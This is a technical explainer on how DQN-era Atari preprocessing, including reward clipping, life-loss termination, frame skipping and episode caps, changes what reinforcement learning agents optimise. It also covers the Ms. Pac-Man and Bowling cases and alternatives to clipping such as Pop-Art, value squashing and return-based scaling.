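# Atari preprocessing conventions that change what reinforcement learning agents optimise

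## Atari games as a training task, and the settings introduced with DQN

Atari preprocessing is the set of changes that researchers make to Atari 2600 video games before a reinforcement learning agent trains on them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. The natural reward in an Atari game is points, but most training code gives the agent altered points, often over a stretch of play shorter than a whole game, and lets it choose an action only on every fourth frame of the game's video. These conventions come largely from DQN (Deep Q-Network), an agent that DeepMind presented in 2013 and, in a stronger version, in *Nature* in 2015.

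Four of the changes affect what the agent maximises or what researchers measure afterwards. Reward clipping sets every reward above 1 to 1 and every reward below −1 to −1. Life-loss termination makes the learning algorithm treat each lost life as the end of an episode (one run of play from start to finish). Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for a fixed number of frames (screen images). An episode cap stops play after a set number of frames, even if the game is not over.

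### How an agent plays through the ALE

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the software that most researchers use to connect an agent to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The software, known as ALE, is built on Stella, an emulator that reproduces the console on a modern computer. The emulator draws 60 frames per second of game time, each an image of 210 by 160 pixels in up to 128 colours. The agent acts by choosing one of nine joystick positions, with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions in all. Many games ignore some of these, and the games in DeepMind's first experiments had between 4 and 18 valid actions.

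The ALE returns the new frame and a reward, which is the change in the player's score since the previous time step, so most rewards are 0. In Pong, a point for the opponent gives −1. An episode begins with a reset and ends when the game does, which in many games is when the player loses the last life. Losing an earlier life usually doesn't change the score, so it doesn't affect the reward, but the ALE reports lives separately. The ALE also offers an optional frame limit because a few games can continue forever. In Tennis, for example, an agent can stall indefinitely by never serving.

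Two properties of the emulator explain several of the DQN settings. It is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. A single frame also leaves out information that matters, such as which way the ball is moving in Pong.

### Return, value and bootstrapping

An agent that learns from rewards needs a way to compare a point now with a point later. The usual quantity is the return, the sum of all rewards from decision step $t$ to the end of the episode at step $T$, with later rewards shrunk:

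$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

A decision step is one choice of action, and with frame skipping it covers several frames. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and it fixes how much a reward $k$ decision steps away counts:

$$\text{weight of a reward } k \text{ steps away} = \gamma^k$$

Small differences in $\gamma$ can greatly change the weight of delayed rewards. The 2015 DQN used $\gamma = 0.99$ with a decision every 4 frames, so a reward ten seconds away is 150 decisions ahead and is worth 0.22 of its undiscounted value. Bellemare and colleagues had used 0.999 with a decision every 5 frames, which makes the same reward worth 0.89 of its undiscounted value.

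The value of an action is the return that an agent can expect after taking it. For the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) the definition is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\pi$ the policy. If an agent knew $Q^*$, it could play optimally by always taking the action with the highest value.

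DQN trains a neural network to estimate these values. It does not wait for the end of the game to find out what the return was. It uses bootstrapping: it takes the next reward, adds the network's own discounted estimate for the situation $s'$ that follows, and moves its old estimate towards the total,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

There is one exception, and two of the four settings depend on it. When the algorithm receives a signal that the episode has ended, the target is just $y = r$, since no reward can follow. If code sends this signal while the game is still running, the network learns to expect no reward after that point.

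### Two different sums

Papers on Atari agents report the game score, the plain sum of points over a whole game. Write $p_f$ for the points won at frame $f$ and $F$ for the last frame:

$$\text{game score} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} p_f$$

The training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm in fact maximises, looks like this once the DQN settings are in place:

$$\text{training objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, \mathrm{clip}(r_k)\right]$$

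Here $r_k$ is the total points won during the frames of decision step $k$, the clip function limits that total to the range −1 to 1, and $K$ is the last step before the algorithm receives the termination signal.

An invented game shows how much the game score can differ from the sum the agent optimises. The player has two lives. The agent wins 10 points at decision step 10, loses a life at step 100, wins 200 points at step 150 and loses its last life at step 300. The game score is 210. Discounting at 0.99 alone reduces this to 53.3, of which 44.3 comes from the 200-point reward. Clipping both rewards to 1 as well reduces the sum to 1.13. If losing a life also ends the episode, the sum from the opening position stops at step 100 and comes to 0.90. The 200-point reward makes up 95% of the game score but contributes nothing to this last sum. The algorithm can still learn to collect those points,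 because it treats play after the lost life as a new episode with its own values.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih et al. (2013) clipped rewards only during training and evaluated their agents on the unmodified games. For Breakout and Seaquest, they plotted the average score, which fluctuated between evaluations, and the network's average predicted value, which rose smoothly. They presented the predicted value as the steadier sign of progress. However, it estimates clipped, discounted reward, so it indicates progress on the training objective and can in principle rise while the score stays the same.

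Even without reward clipping or life-loss termination, discounting would make the sum an agent is trained to maximise differ from the undiscounted score used to evaluate it. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, defend training on the discounted sum because in practice it generally leads to better undiscounted scores and because it gives agents a reason not to put off scoring. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accepts that the mismatch may even be desirable, as a kind of test setting, but thinks it gets too little attention. He asks researchers to state the discount factors they use for training and evaluation. For Atari, the evaluation factor is normally 1.

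Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximise the score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would take to be the aim. A strange-looking policy can therefore do well under the game's original scoring, even without preprocessing.

### Why one agent for dozens of games

None of this would be necessary if researchers adjusted each agent to each game, but Bellemare and colleagues built the ALE to discourage that. They wanted to test general competence, the ability to do well across many games without information specific to any of them. Atari games suit this purpose because they differ widely, people find them challenging, and commercial designers made them without reinforcement learning in mind.

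A fair test of generality also requires a single set of hyperparameters, the numbers a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the network). Otherwise the researcher's knowledge of the game affects the result. Mnih and colleagues used one network design and one set of hyperparameters for seven games, with one exception in Space Invaders. The 2015 version extended this to 49 games.

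Atari games differ widely in the size of their scores. In the 2013 comparison, the expert human scored 31 in Breakout and 28,010 in Seaquest. A learning rate that suits rewards of one size can be far too large or too small for another, which is the main reason DQN clips rewards.

The same spread makes raw scores useless for comparing games with each other, so DeepMind rescaled them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 account of the *Nature* results, gives the formula for the human-normalised score:

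$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Human-normalised scores set random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%. On this scale, DQN's 2013 results are about 560% in Breakout (168 points, against 1.2 for random play) and about 6% in Seaquest (1,705 points, against 110). Both percentages use game scores rather than the discounted sum of clipped rewards that the network learned to predict.

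### The DQN pipeline, step by step

The settings that people now call "the DQN preprocessing" come partly from earlier work on the ALE, partly from the 2013 paper and partly from the 2015 *Nature* paper. They appear below in the order in which data passes through them, screen first, then reward, then episode boundaries.

1. Action repeat, or frame skipping. The emulator executes each chosen action for $k$ frames, and the score changes over those frames add up to one reward. This comes from earlier ALE work, where $k$ was 5. Castro credits the change to 4 to the 2015 paper, but Mnih and colleagues already used 4 in 2013. Running the emulator costs much less computing time than running the network, so the agent gets through roughly four times as many games in the same time.

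2. Pooling of two frames. The code takes, for each pixel, the brighter value from the last two frames of the repeat. The console often drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow fade of 1970s television screens to hide the flicker. Earlier ALE agents averaged the colours of successive frames for the same reason; taking the maximum dates from 2015. Its absence explains the 2013 exception for Space Invaders. With a skip of 4 the lasers blinked in step with the agent's observations and became invisible, so Mnih and colleagues used a skip of 3 for that game. The 2015 version, with pooling, used 4 everywhere.

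3. Greyscale and resizing. The code discards colour and shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, from 33,600 pixels to 7,056. This dates from 2013. At that time the code first shrank the frame to 110 by 84 and then cut out a square around the playing area, only because the available graphics-card software expected square inputs. The 2015 version resized the whole screen directly.

4. Stacking of four frames. The network receives the four most recent processed images together, which lets it work out the direction of movement. This too dates from 2013. Combined with a skip of 4 and pooling, the stack spans 14 frames of play, a little under a quarter of a second, and half of all frames never reach the network.

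5. Reward clipping. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. The 2015 paper describes clipping at those limits. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the results are the same. Machado and colleagues describe a milder alternative that some agents have used: dividing every reward by the size of the first non-zero one.

6. The life-loss signal. In games with a life counter, the 2015 DQN treated each lost life as the end of an episode during training, and still played whole games for evaluation. Bellemare and colleagues had ended episodes only at game over, and Mnih and colleagues describe no life signal in 2013.

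7. Random no-op starts. At the start of each episode the agent does nothing for a random number of actions, up to 30. This is another addition of 2015. Since the emulator is deterministic, an agent could otherwise memorise one good sequence of moves. Later versions of the ALE added sticky actions, a stronger source of randomness, for the same purpose.

8. The episode cap. Bellemare and colleagues stopped every episode after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, and the 2015 evaluation also allowed five minutes per game. Current ALE software has a default of 108,000 frames, which is half an hour. Castro's table of options credits that default to the 2013 ALE paper, but the experiments in it used the shorter limit.

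Two of the four settings that alter the reward sums, frame skipping and the episode cap, are older than DQN. Reward clipping in this form dates from 2013, and life-loss termination from 2015. Researchers usually implement the settings as wrappers, which are pieces of code between the game and the agent, and different libraries switch on different ones by default.

The table relates each of the four settings to the formula for the training objective. The last column marks whether the setting also applies when researchers measure the game score.

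| Setting | Part of the formula it touches | Effect on the sum | Active when researchers measure the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Reward, $r_k$ | Every non-zero reward counts as 1 or −1 | No |
| Life-loss termination | Episode end, $K$ | The sum stops at the next lost life | No |
| Frame skipping | Time step, $k$ | One factor of $\gamma$ covers several frames | Yes |
| Episode cap | Horizon, the largest possible $K$ | Play stops at a fixed number of frames | Yes |

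## What an agent maximises when rewards are clipped to the range −1 to 1

Reward clipping replaces the reward $r$ of each decision step by

$$\mathrm{clip}(r) = \max(-1,\ \min(1,\ r))$$

Clipping turns a reward of 25 points into 1 and a penalty of 100 points into −1, and leaves a reward of 0 unchanged. The first version of DQN used the sign of the reward instead (1 for any gain, −1 for any loss), which gives the same result because Atari scores are whole numbers.

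The choice between clipping rewards and taking their sign starts to matter when researchers reuse the code on another task. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved their Atari agents to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. Clipping leaves these rewards unchanged, but taking the sign would turn both 0.01 and 0.99 into 1, so the agent would get the maximum reward for barely adequate control.

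### Why DQN clips rewards

Mnih and colleagues wanted one learning rate to suit every game, and they clipped rewards because that limits the size of the error derivatives. The update rule shows the connection. After each observed step, DQN changes its parameters $\theta$ by roughly

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $y$ is the target and $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the estimate fastest. The size of the correction is proportional to the gap between target and estimate. Suppose an untrained network estimates 0 everywhere. The first point won in Pong gives a gap of 1, and the first 1,600-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man gives a gap of 1,600, so the same learning rate produces a correction 1,600 times as large. With clipping, both gaps are 1. Clipping also puts a ceiling on every value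 the network has to represent, whatever the game:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \cdot 1 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99$$

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the updates to every layer below the last. Larger targets produce both larger errors and larger weights in the last layer, and the updates to the lower layers depend on the product of the two.

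Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured the gradients, which are used to compute each update to the network, in 57 Atari games. They used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate values. With raw rewards, the typical gradient size differed between games by more than six orders of magnitude. With DQN's clipping, it still differed by almost four. Some of that narrowing comes from a separate DQN setting that limits the gap $y - Q(s,a)$ to the range −1 to 1, which they switched on and off together with reward clipping.

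Rare large rewards can also disrupt learning within a single task. In a toy experiment from the same paper, a small network was trained to convert binary numbers into their values. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate low enough to limit the disruption from these large values, but at that rate it made almost no progress between them.

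Mnih and colleagues noted that clipping prevents the agent from telling rewards of different sizes apart, which could hurt its play. Castro describes clipped rewards as partially observable, because the agent receives the same number for a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000, even though they may come from very different situations. The network can still distinguish a ghost from a pellet on the screen, but it gets no training signal that the ghost is worth more.

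### From points to a count of scoring steps

How far clipping changes the objective depends on the mix of reward sizes in the game. The simplest case is a game in which every non-zero reward is either $+c$ or $-c$, for some whole number $c$. Clipping then divides each reward by $c$, and for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k\, \mathrm{clip}(r_k)\right] = \frac{1}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k\, r_k\right]$$

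When clipping divides every policy's return by the same positive number $c$, the ranking of policies doesn't change, so the best policy is the same with and without clipping. In Pong, $c$ is 1, so clipping has no effect.

Rescaling rewards can still change how well an agent learns. Hessel and colleagues tested this on a row of nine states, where moving left lost a point, moving right earned a small reward and reaching the right-hand end earned a bonus. They multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which can't alter the best policy, but their simple agent's performance fell rapidly once the rewards were much larger or smaller than the originals. In a game with equal-sized rewards, clipping brings the numbers to a convenient scale without changing the best policy.

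Most Atari games have rewards of several sizes. If they are all positive, each scoring step counts as 1 and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[r_k > 0]\right]$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the discounted number of decision steps on which the agent scores. Leaving discounting aside, the game score factors as

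$$\text{game score} = (\text{number of scoring steps}) \times (\text{average points per scoring step})$$

and clipping keeps only the first factor. That is harmless as long as every sensible way of playing earns about the same average, since the policy that scores most often then also has the highest score. It goes wrong when a player can choose between many small rewards and a few large ones. Hessel and colleagues think that scoring frequency is a very good guide in many Atari games. van Hasselt and colleagues agree that it works there, but they count it as knowledge about Atari built into a supposedly general agent, with no guarantee that it holds elsewhere.

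Clipping can make an agent choose a small early reward over a much larger later one. Suppose an agent can have either 25 points now or 1,600 points $k$ decision steps later. With raw rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is better when $1600 \times 0.99^k > 25$, which is true for delays of up to 413 steps, or nearly 28 seconds of play. With clipped rewards, both options give a reward of 1, so the agent takes the 25 points even if the larger reward is only one step later.

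Clipping also changes how an agent chooses between uncertain rewards. A 51% chance of 25 points has an expected value of 12.75 points, and a 50% chance of 1,600 points has an expected value of 800. After clipping, the expected values are 0.51 and 0.50, so the agent chooses the first option.

When a game also takes points away, the clipped sum is the number of gains minus the number of losses, whatever their sizes. Losing 1 point cancels a gain of 100. Suppose a manoeuvre loses 1 point on each of two steps and then wins 100. It adds 98 to the game score, but its clipped return is −1 before discounting, so an agent that maximises the clipped sum is better off doing nothing. A manoeuvre that wins 1 point twice and then loses 100 has a clipped return of +1, so the agent would gain by repeating it even though it lowers the game score by 98 each time.

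### Summing comes before clipping

With frame skipping, the usual code adds up the points of the four frames and clips the total. Clipping each frame's points first and then adding would give a different objective:

$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\sum_{f=1}^{4} p_f\right) \quad \text{versus} \quad \sum_{f=1}^{4} \mathrm{clip}(p_f)$$

The usual order is to sum the rewards from four frames and then clip the total. If the agent eats two 25-point pellets on different frames, this gives 1, whereas clipping each frame's reward before summing gives 2. If it wins 100 points on one frame and loses 1 on another, summing first gives 1, because the total of 99 is positive, and clipping first gives 0. Summing first keeps every reward within −1 and 1, as the DQN design requires, while clipping first would allow rewards of up to 4.

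Summing rewards before clipping therefore merges events. An agent can collect at most one unit of clipped reward per decision step, or 15 per second, however fast it scores. Whether two events merge also depends on where the boundaries between decision steps fall. Two pellets eaten three frames apart land in the same step one time in four and in neighbouring steps otherwise, so two games with the same score can have different clipped returns. The equal-size argument above therefore holds only if each step contains at most one reward. Pong meets that condition because the game has to put a new ball into play after every point.

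The total clipped reward also depends on how quickly a game adds points to the score. If the game adds a 100-point bonus all at once, the agent receives a clipped reward of 1. If it adds one point per frame, the bonus is spread over 25 decision steps of four frames each. Each step's raw reward of 4 is clipped to 1, so the agent receives 25 in total.

### Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, which special pills make edible for a short time. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600. Five pellets eaten on five separate decision steps are worth 125 points and have a clipped return of 5, or 4.90 with discounting. One 1,600-point ghost has a clipped return of 1. Clipping therefore ranks the five pellets above the ghost, although the ghost is worth nearly thirteen times as many points.

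The best ghost is worth as many points as 64 pellets, so a player who maximises the score should accept a long chase to get it. Clipping turns any positive reward into 1, so an agent trained on clipped rewards gains as much from a pellet as from a ghost, whatever their point values. For this agent, a chase is worthwhile only if it takes no longer than eating another pellet. It will still eat ghosts that cross its path, but it has no reason to go after them.

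Van Hasselt and colleagues trained two Double DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man for 200 million frames. One used the usual reward clipping. The other used Pop-Art, which continually rescales the learning targets to a standard size so that the agent can train on raw rewards. They report that the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts actively. The clipped agent averaged 2,711 points and the Pop-Art agent 4,964. These are human-normalised scores of 36% and 70%, where random play (307 points) is 0% and the human reference (6,952 points) is 100%.

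The behaviour matches the derivation, but the evidence is a description of how the agents played, with no count of ghosts eaten. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the clipped agent's score comes from an earlier paper and the Pop-Art agent trained without reward clipping or DQN's limit on the error.

The score gap alone is weak evidence about ghost hunting, because better learning algorithms can close it with clipping still in place. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) used clipped rewards to train Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. In Ms. Pac-Man, Rainbow scored 4,738, close to the Pop-Art agent, and Rainbow-IQN scored 6,755, although the test conditions differed from those of van Hasselt and colleagues. The human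 record was 290,090, far above all of these agents' scores.

### Bowling

Toromanoff and colleagues write that an agent trained with clipped rewards learns to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling. By their account, the best human play is ten strikes in a row, which earns a single reward of 300, but clipping reduces that reward to 1, so the agent does best by knocking the pins down one by one.

A game of bowling has ten turns, called frames, with up to two balls each. Knocking down all ten pins with the first ball is a strike, worth 10 plus the pins from the next two balls. Knocking them all down with two balls is a spare, worth 10 plus the pins from the next ball. Any other turn is worth the pins that fell. The Farama Foundation's ALE documentation confirms that the points for one turn may depend on later turns, and gives the maximum as 300 points for 12 strikes. Twelve strikes are possible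 because a strike in the last turn earns two extra balls.

The reward in the ALE is the change in the score counter, so the clipped return of a game of bowling is the number of decision steps on which the counter changes. That number depends on when the counter is updated, which the rules of bowling don't specify. The table gives the undiscounted clipped return of three complete games under three possible update timings.

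| Way of playing | Game score | Counter moves after every ball | Counter moves once a turn's total is known | Counter moves only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pin with each ball | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine pins, then one, in every turn (all spares) | 190 | 21 | 10 | 1 |
| Twelve strikes | 300 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

If the score counter changes after every ball, half of the claim holds. A perfect game has a clipped return of 12 and a 20-point game has one of 20, so an agent trained on clipped rewards would do better to avoid most strikes. It would have no reason to avoid spares, because an all-spare game gives 21 rewards, the maximum, since no game has more than 21 balls. It would also gain nothing by knocking down pins one at a time, because a turn of five pins and then four has the same clipped return as a turn of one and one.

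If the counter is updated only when a turn's total is known, as on a paper score sheet, all three games have the same clipped return. The agent still has a weaker incentive to avoid strikes, because the points for a strike are added only after two more balls. If the next turn is ordinary, the totals of both turns are also added at the same moment, as a single reward.

The single reward of 300 that Toromanoff and colleagues describe fits only the last column, where the counter stays still until the game ends. In that case, every game that scores any points has a clipped return of 1, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding strikes. Their conclusion about the behaviour could be right, but it does not follow from the reason they give.

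The published scores are not enough to answer the question either. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN both averaged 29.92 points in Bowling, against 23.48 for random play and 160.7 for the human reference. A strike or spare is worth at least 10 points, so these agents made fewer than three per game on average. Agents that had never learned to aim would produce the same score. The score doesn't match a strategy of knocking down one pin per ball, which would give only 20. Rainbow-IQN reached 29.64 after 10 million frames of training and barely improved over the next 190 million, which looks more like an agent stuck in an early habit than one refining a strategy.

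Clipping does not by itself limit an agent to 30 points in Bowling. In the comparison by van Hasselt and colleagues, Double DQN averaged 68.1 with clipping and 102.1 with Pop-Art. A game without strikes or spares can score at most 90, nine pins in each of ten turns, so the Pop-Art agent must have made some, while the clipped agent could have averaged 68.1 without any. This is only weak evidence that clipping leads to fewer strikes and spares, because an agent could also average 68.1 with a few of them and many poor turns.

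Discounting is a rival explanation. Hessel and colleagues trained an agent on undiscounted returns. It performed very poorly overall, but in Bowling it beat both Rainbow and Ape-X, a version of DQN that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Discounting could plausibly hurt in this game because the bonus for a strike depends on balls the player has yet to roll. However, the undiscounted agent also differed from Rainbow and Ape-X in using Pop-Art instead of clipping, so its result can't show which difference mattered.

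Toromanoff and colleagues give no count of strikes, spares or pins per ball to support their claim, and nobody seems to have published one since. Recording the score counter during a few games of random play, including at least one strike and one spare, would show which column of the table applies without training an agent. Testing the behaviour itself would require training two agents that differ only in reward clipping and counting the strikes and spares each makes per game.

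## What happens when clipping is removed or replaced

Removing clipping corrects the distorted objective by training the agent on the raw points that the game awards, but this change alone often ruins learning. In one experiment on 57 games, a standard agent trained on raw points learned nothing in at least half of them. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the raw points and control their scale in other ways. Several of these methods work well, but in some comparisons clipped agents still reach higher game scores than agents trained on raw points.

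### Why raw rewards break training

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradients in Double DQN with raw rewards, with clipped rewards, and with Pop-Art in place of clipping. With Pop-Art, the typical gradient size was between roughly 1 and 20 for 95% of the games. That range spans less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four for clipping and more than six for raw rewards.

If gradients span six orders of magnitude across games, a learning rate that suits a game in the middle of the range is about a thousand times too high for the games with the largest gradients, where a single update can destroy what the network has learned. The same rate is about a thousand times too low for the games with the smallest gradients, so the network barely changes.

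The scale of an agent's learning targets depends on more than the size of individual rewards. According to Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, it also depends on how often rewards arrive and how well the agent already plays. Clipping limits only the size of rewards, so a clipped agent that scores on every tenth step still has much larger targets than one that scores on every thousandth. Choosing a fixed divisor for each game in advance doesn't work either, because the targets change as the agent's play changes. In their experiment, the running average of the learning targets rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, it also changed by several orders of magnitude within one training run.

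### Pop-Art step by step

Pop-Art leaves the rewards alone and rescales the learning targets. The name abbreviates "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer computes a normalised value $n$, and two running statistics convert it back into points:

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma\, n(s,a) + \mu, \qquad n(s,a) = w\,\phi(s) + b$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the output of the layers below the last one, $w$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and bias for action $a$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of past targets. The algorithm does the following for each observed step.

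1. It computes the usual target $y$ (the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation) in points, using the raw reward.

2. It moves the statistics towards the new target, with a step size $\beta$ and a running mean of squared targets $\nu$:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

3. It rewrites the last layer so that every value in points stays as it was:

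$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

4. It takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the normalised error, $(y-\mu')/\sigma' - n(s,a)$.

An example shows why step 3 matters. A network has a single feature, with $w = 0.5$, $b = 0$, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, so $\nu = 1$. A state with $\phi = 2$ has value 1, and a state with $\phi = 6$ has value 3. The first state then receives a target of 100, with $\beta = 0.1$. The new mean is 10. The new mean square is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000.9$, so the new standard deviation is $\sqrt{900.9}$, or about 30.

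Step 3 changes the weight to $0.5/30 = 0.0167$ and the bias to $-10/30 = -0.333$. The first state's normalised value is now −0.3, so its unnormalised value is still $30 \times (-0.3) + 10 = 1$. The second state's normalised value is now −0.233, so its unnormalised value is still 3. Without step 3, the new statistics would have changed the two unnormalised values to 40 and 100, even though the agent had learned nothing new about the second state.

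The target of 100 becomes 3 in normalised units, so the error is 3.3 instead of 99. The signal that reaches the lower layers is the error times the last layer's weight. It is $3.3 \times 0.0167 = 0.055$ with Pop-Art and $99 \times 0.5 = 49.5$ without it, a reduction by a factor of $\sigma'^2 = 900$. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, in general, plain gradient descent with Pop-Art is equivalent to leaving the targets in points and dividing the updates to all layers below the last by $\sigma^2$. This cancels the quadratic growth that makes large targets disruptive to the lower layers.

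The statistics change before the gradient step, so even the first very large reward reaches the network in normalised form. The size of a normalised target also has a limit that depends only on the step size:

$$\left|\frac{y-\mu'}{\sigma'}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

The limit is 3 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested step 3 by removing it on their binary-number task. Rescaling without step 3 learned faster than plain gradient descent, but its errors rose after each large number because the new statistics shifted the outputs for all the small numbers. It needed a small $\beta$ of 0.0001 to limit this. Pop-Art did best with a $\beta$ of about 0.3 and had much lower errors.

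Pop-Art keeps the original discounted objective. Its targets are in game points, and it uses the same $\mu$ and positive $\sigma$ for every action, so normalising never changes which action has the highest value.

### Squashing the values

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, also train on raw rewards, but they have the network learn a compressed version of the value. Their squashing function is

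$$h(z) = \mathrm{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

It grows roughly like a square root. The small linear term keeps the inverse well behaved, and the inverse has an exact formula:

$$h^{-1}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,(u^2 - 1), \qquad \text{where } u = \frac{-1+\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon+|x|)}}{2\varepsilon}$$

To build a target, the algorithm unsquashes the network's estimate for the next state, adds the raw reward, and squashes the total:

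$$y = h\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(Q(s',a')\big)\right)$$

The squashing function $h$ maps a 25-point pellet in Ms. Pac-Man to 4.35 and a 1,600-point ghost to 55.0. The ghost is therefore worth about 13 pellets in the network's training targets, compared with 64 in raw points and one after clipping. Because $h$ is an increasing function, more points always give a higher value.

In a deterministic game, squashing values with $h$ doesn't change the best action, because $h$ preserves their order. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the learned values then converge to $h$ applied to the true optimal values. When outcomes depend on chance, the network learns the average of the squashed outcomes, which can rank two actions differently from their average points. Suppose an agent can choose between 100 points for certain and a 50% chance of 250. The gamble averages 125 points, but its average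 squashed value is half of 17.34, or 8.67, while the certain 100 points have a squashed value of 10.05, so the agent takes the certain points. Sticky actions introduce this kind of chance into Atari games, where the squashed objective then tends to favour safer choices.

The method is also not guaranteed to converge in random environments at useful discount factors. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be below $1/(0.51 \times 100)$, or about 0.02, but Pohlen and colleagues trained with 0.999. They leave this gap to future work.

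### Scaling the error by the statistics of the returns

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave both rewards and values in points and divide only the error by a number $\sigma_R$:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{y - Q(s,a)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]$$

Here $r$ is the reward on one step and $R$ is the return. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally a constant, but here it has a variance because the algorithm sets it to 0 at the last step of an episode. For an episode of $T$ steps and a discount factor near 1, this variance is about $1/T$, so the second term is roughly the mean squared return divided by the episode length.

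The formula estimates how large the errors will be early in training. Schaul and colleagues start from the variance of the error and rewrite the error as the sum of three parts: the reward, the discounted difference between successive values, and a small multiple of the value itself. They treat the parts as independent and replace the values, which the network hasn't learned yet, with observed returns. They then drop the terms and constant factors that matter little when scales differ by orders of magnitude, which leaves the two terms in the formula.

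If every reward in a game is multiplied by 100, both terms are multiplied by 10,000 and $\sigma_R$ by 100, so the scaled error stays the same. The method also enlarges small errors, which clipping can't do. Suppose a game gives 1 point with probability 0.01 on each step, episodes last 1,000 steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The reward variance is 0.0099 and the second term adds about 0.0015, so $\sigma_R$ is about 0.107, and dividing by it makes the errors about nine times as large.

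Return-based scaling keeps the original discounted objective, because dividing the error by a positive number doesn't change the values at which the error is zero. It also has no settings to tune, whereas Pop-Art has at least the step size $\beta$ and needs access to the network's last layer.

### Raw rewards with nothing in place of clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected scores to fall if they only removed clipping, and later experiments found this for some agents. The clearest numbers come from a 2018 study by Hessel and colleagues, who trained a single network to play all 57 games, which it had to recognise from the screen. Their baseline was IMPALA, a DeepMind agent in which many copies of the games feed one central learner. They trained it on clipped and on raw rewards, with and without Pop-Art, which kept separate statistics for each game. Each agent processed about 11.4 billion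 frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents at 200 million each.

The table gives the median human-normalised score over the 57 games. Evaluation began either after a random number of no-op actions or from positions that human players had reached.

| Agent | Clipped, no-op starts | Raw, no-op starts | Clipped, human starts | Raw, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% | 28.5% | 1.0% |
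| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% | 101.5% | 93.7% |

Without Pop-Art, removing clipping reduced the median from 59.7% to the level of random play. A network that learns many games at once is the hardest case, because the games with the largest numbers dominate every update. Hessel and colleagues also trained a version of IMPALA with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation. It did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the gain from Pop-Art came from the rescaling and not from the extra outputs. (Their running text gives 101% for the raw Pop-Art agent with no-op starts, where their table has 107.0%.)

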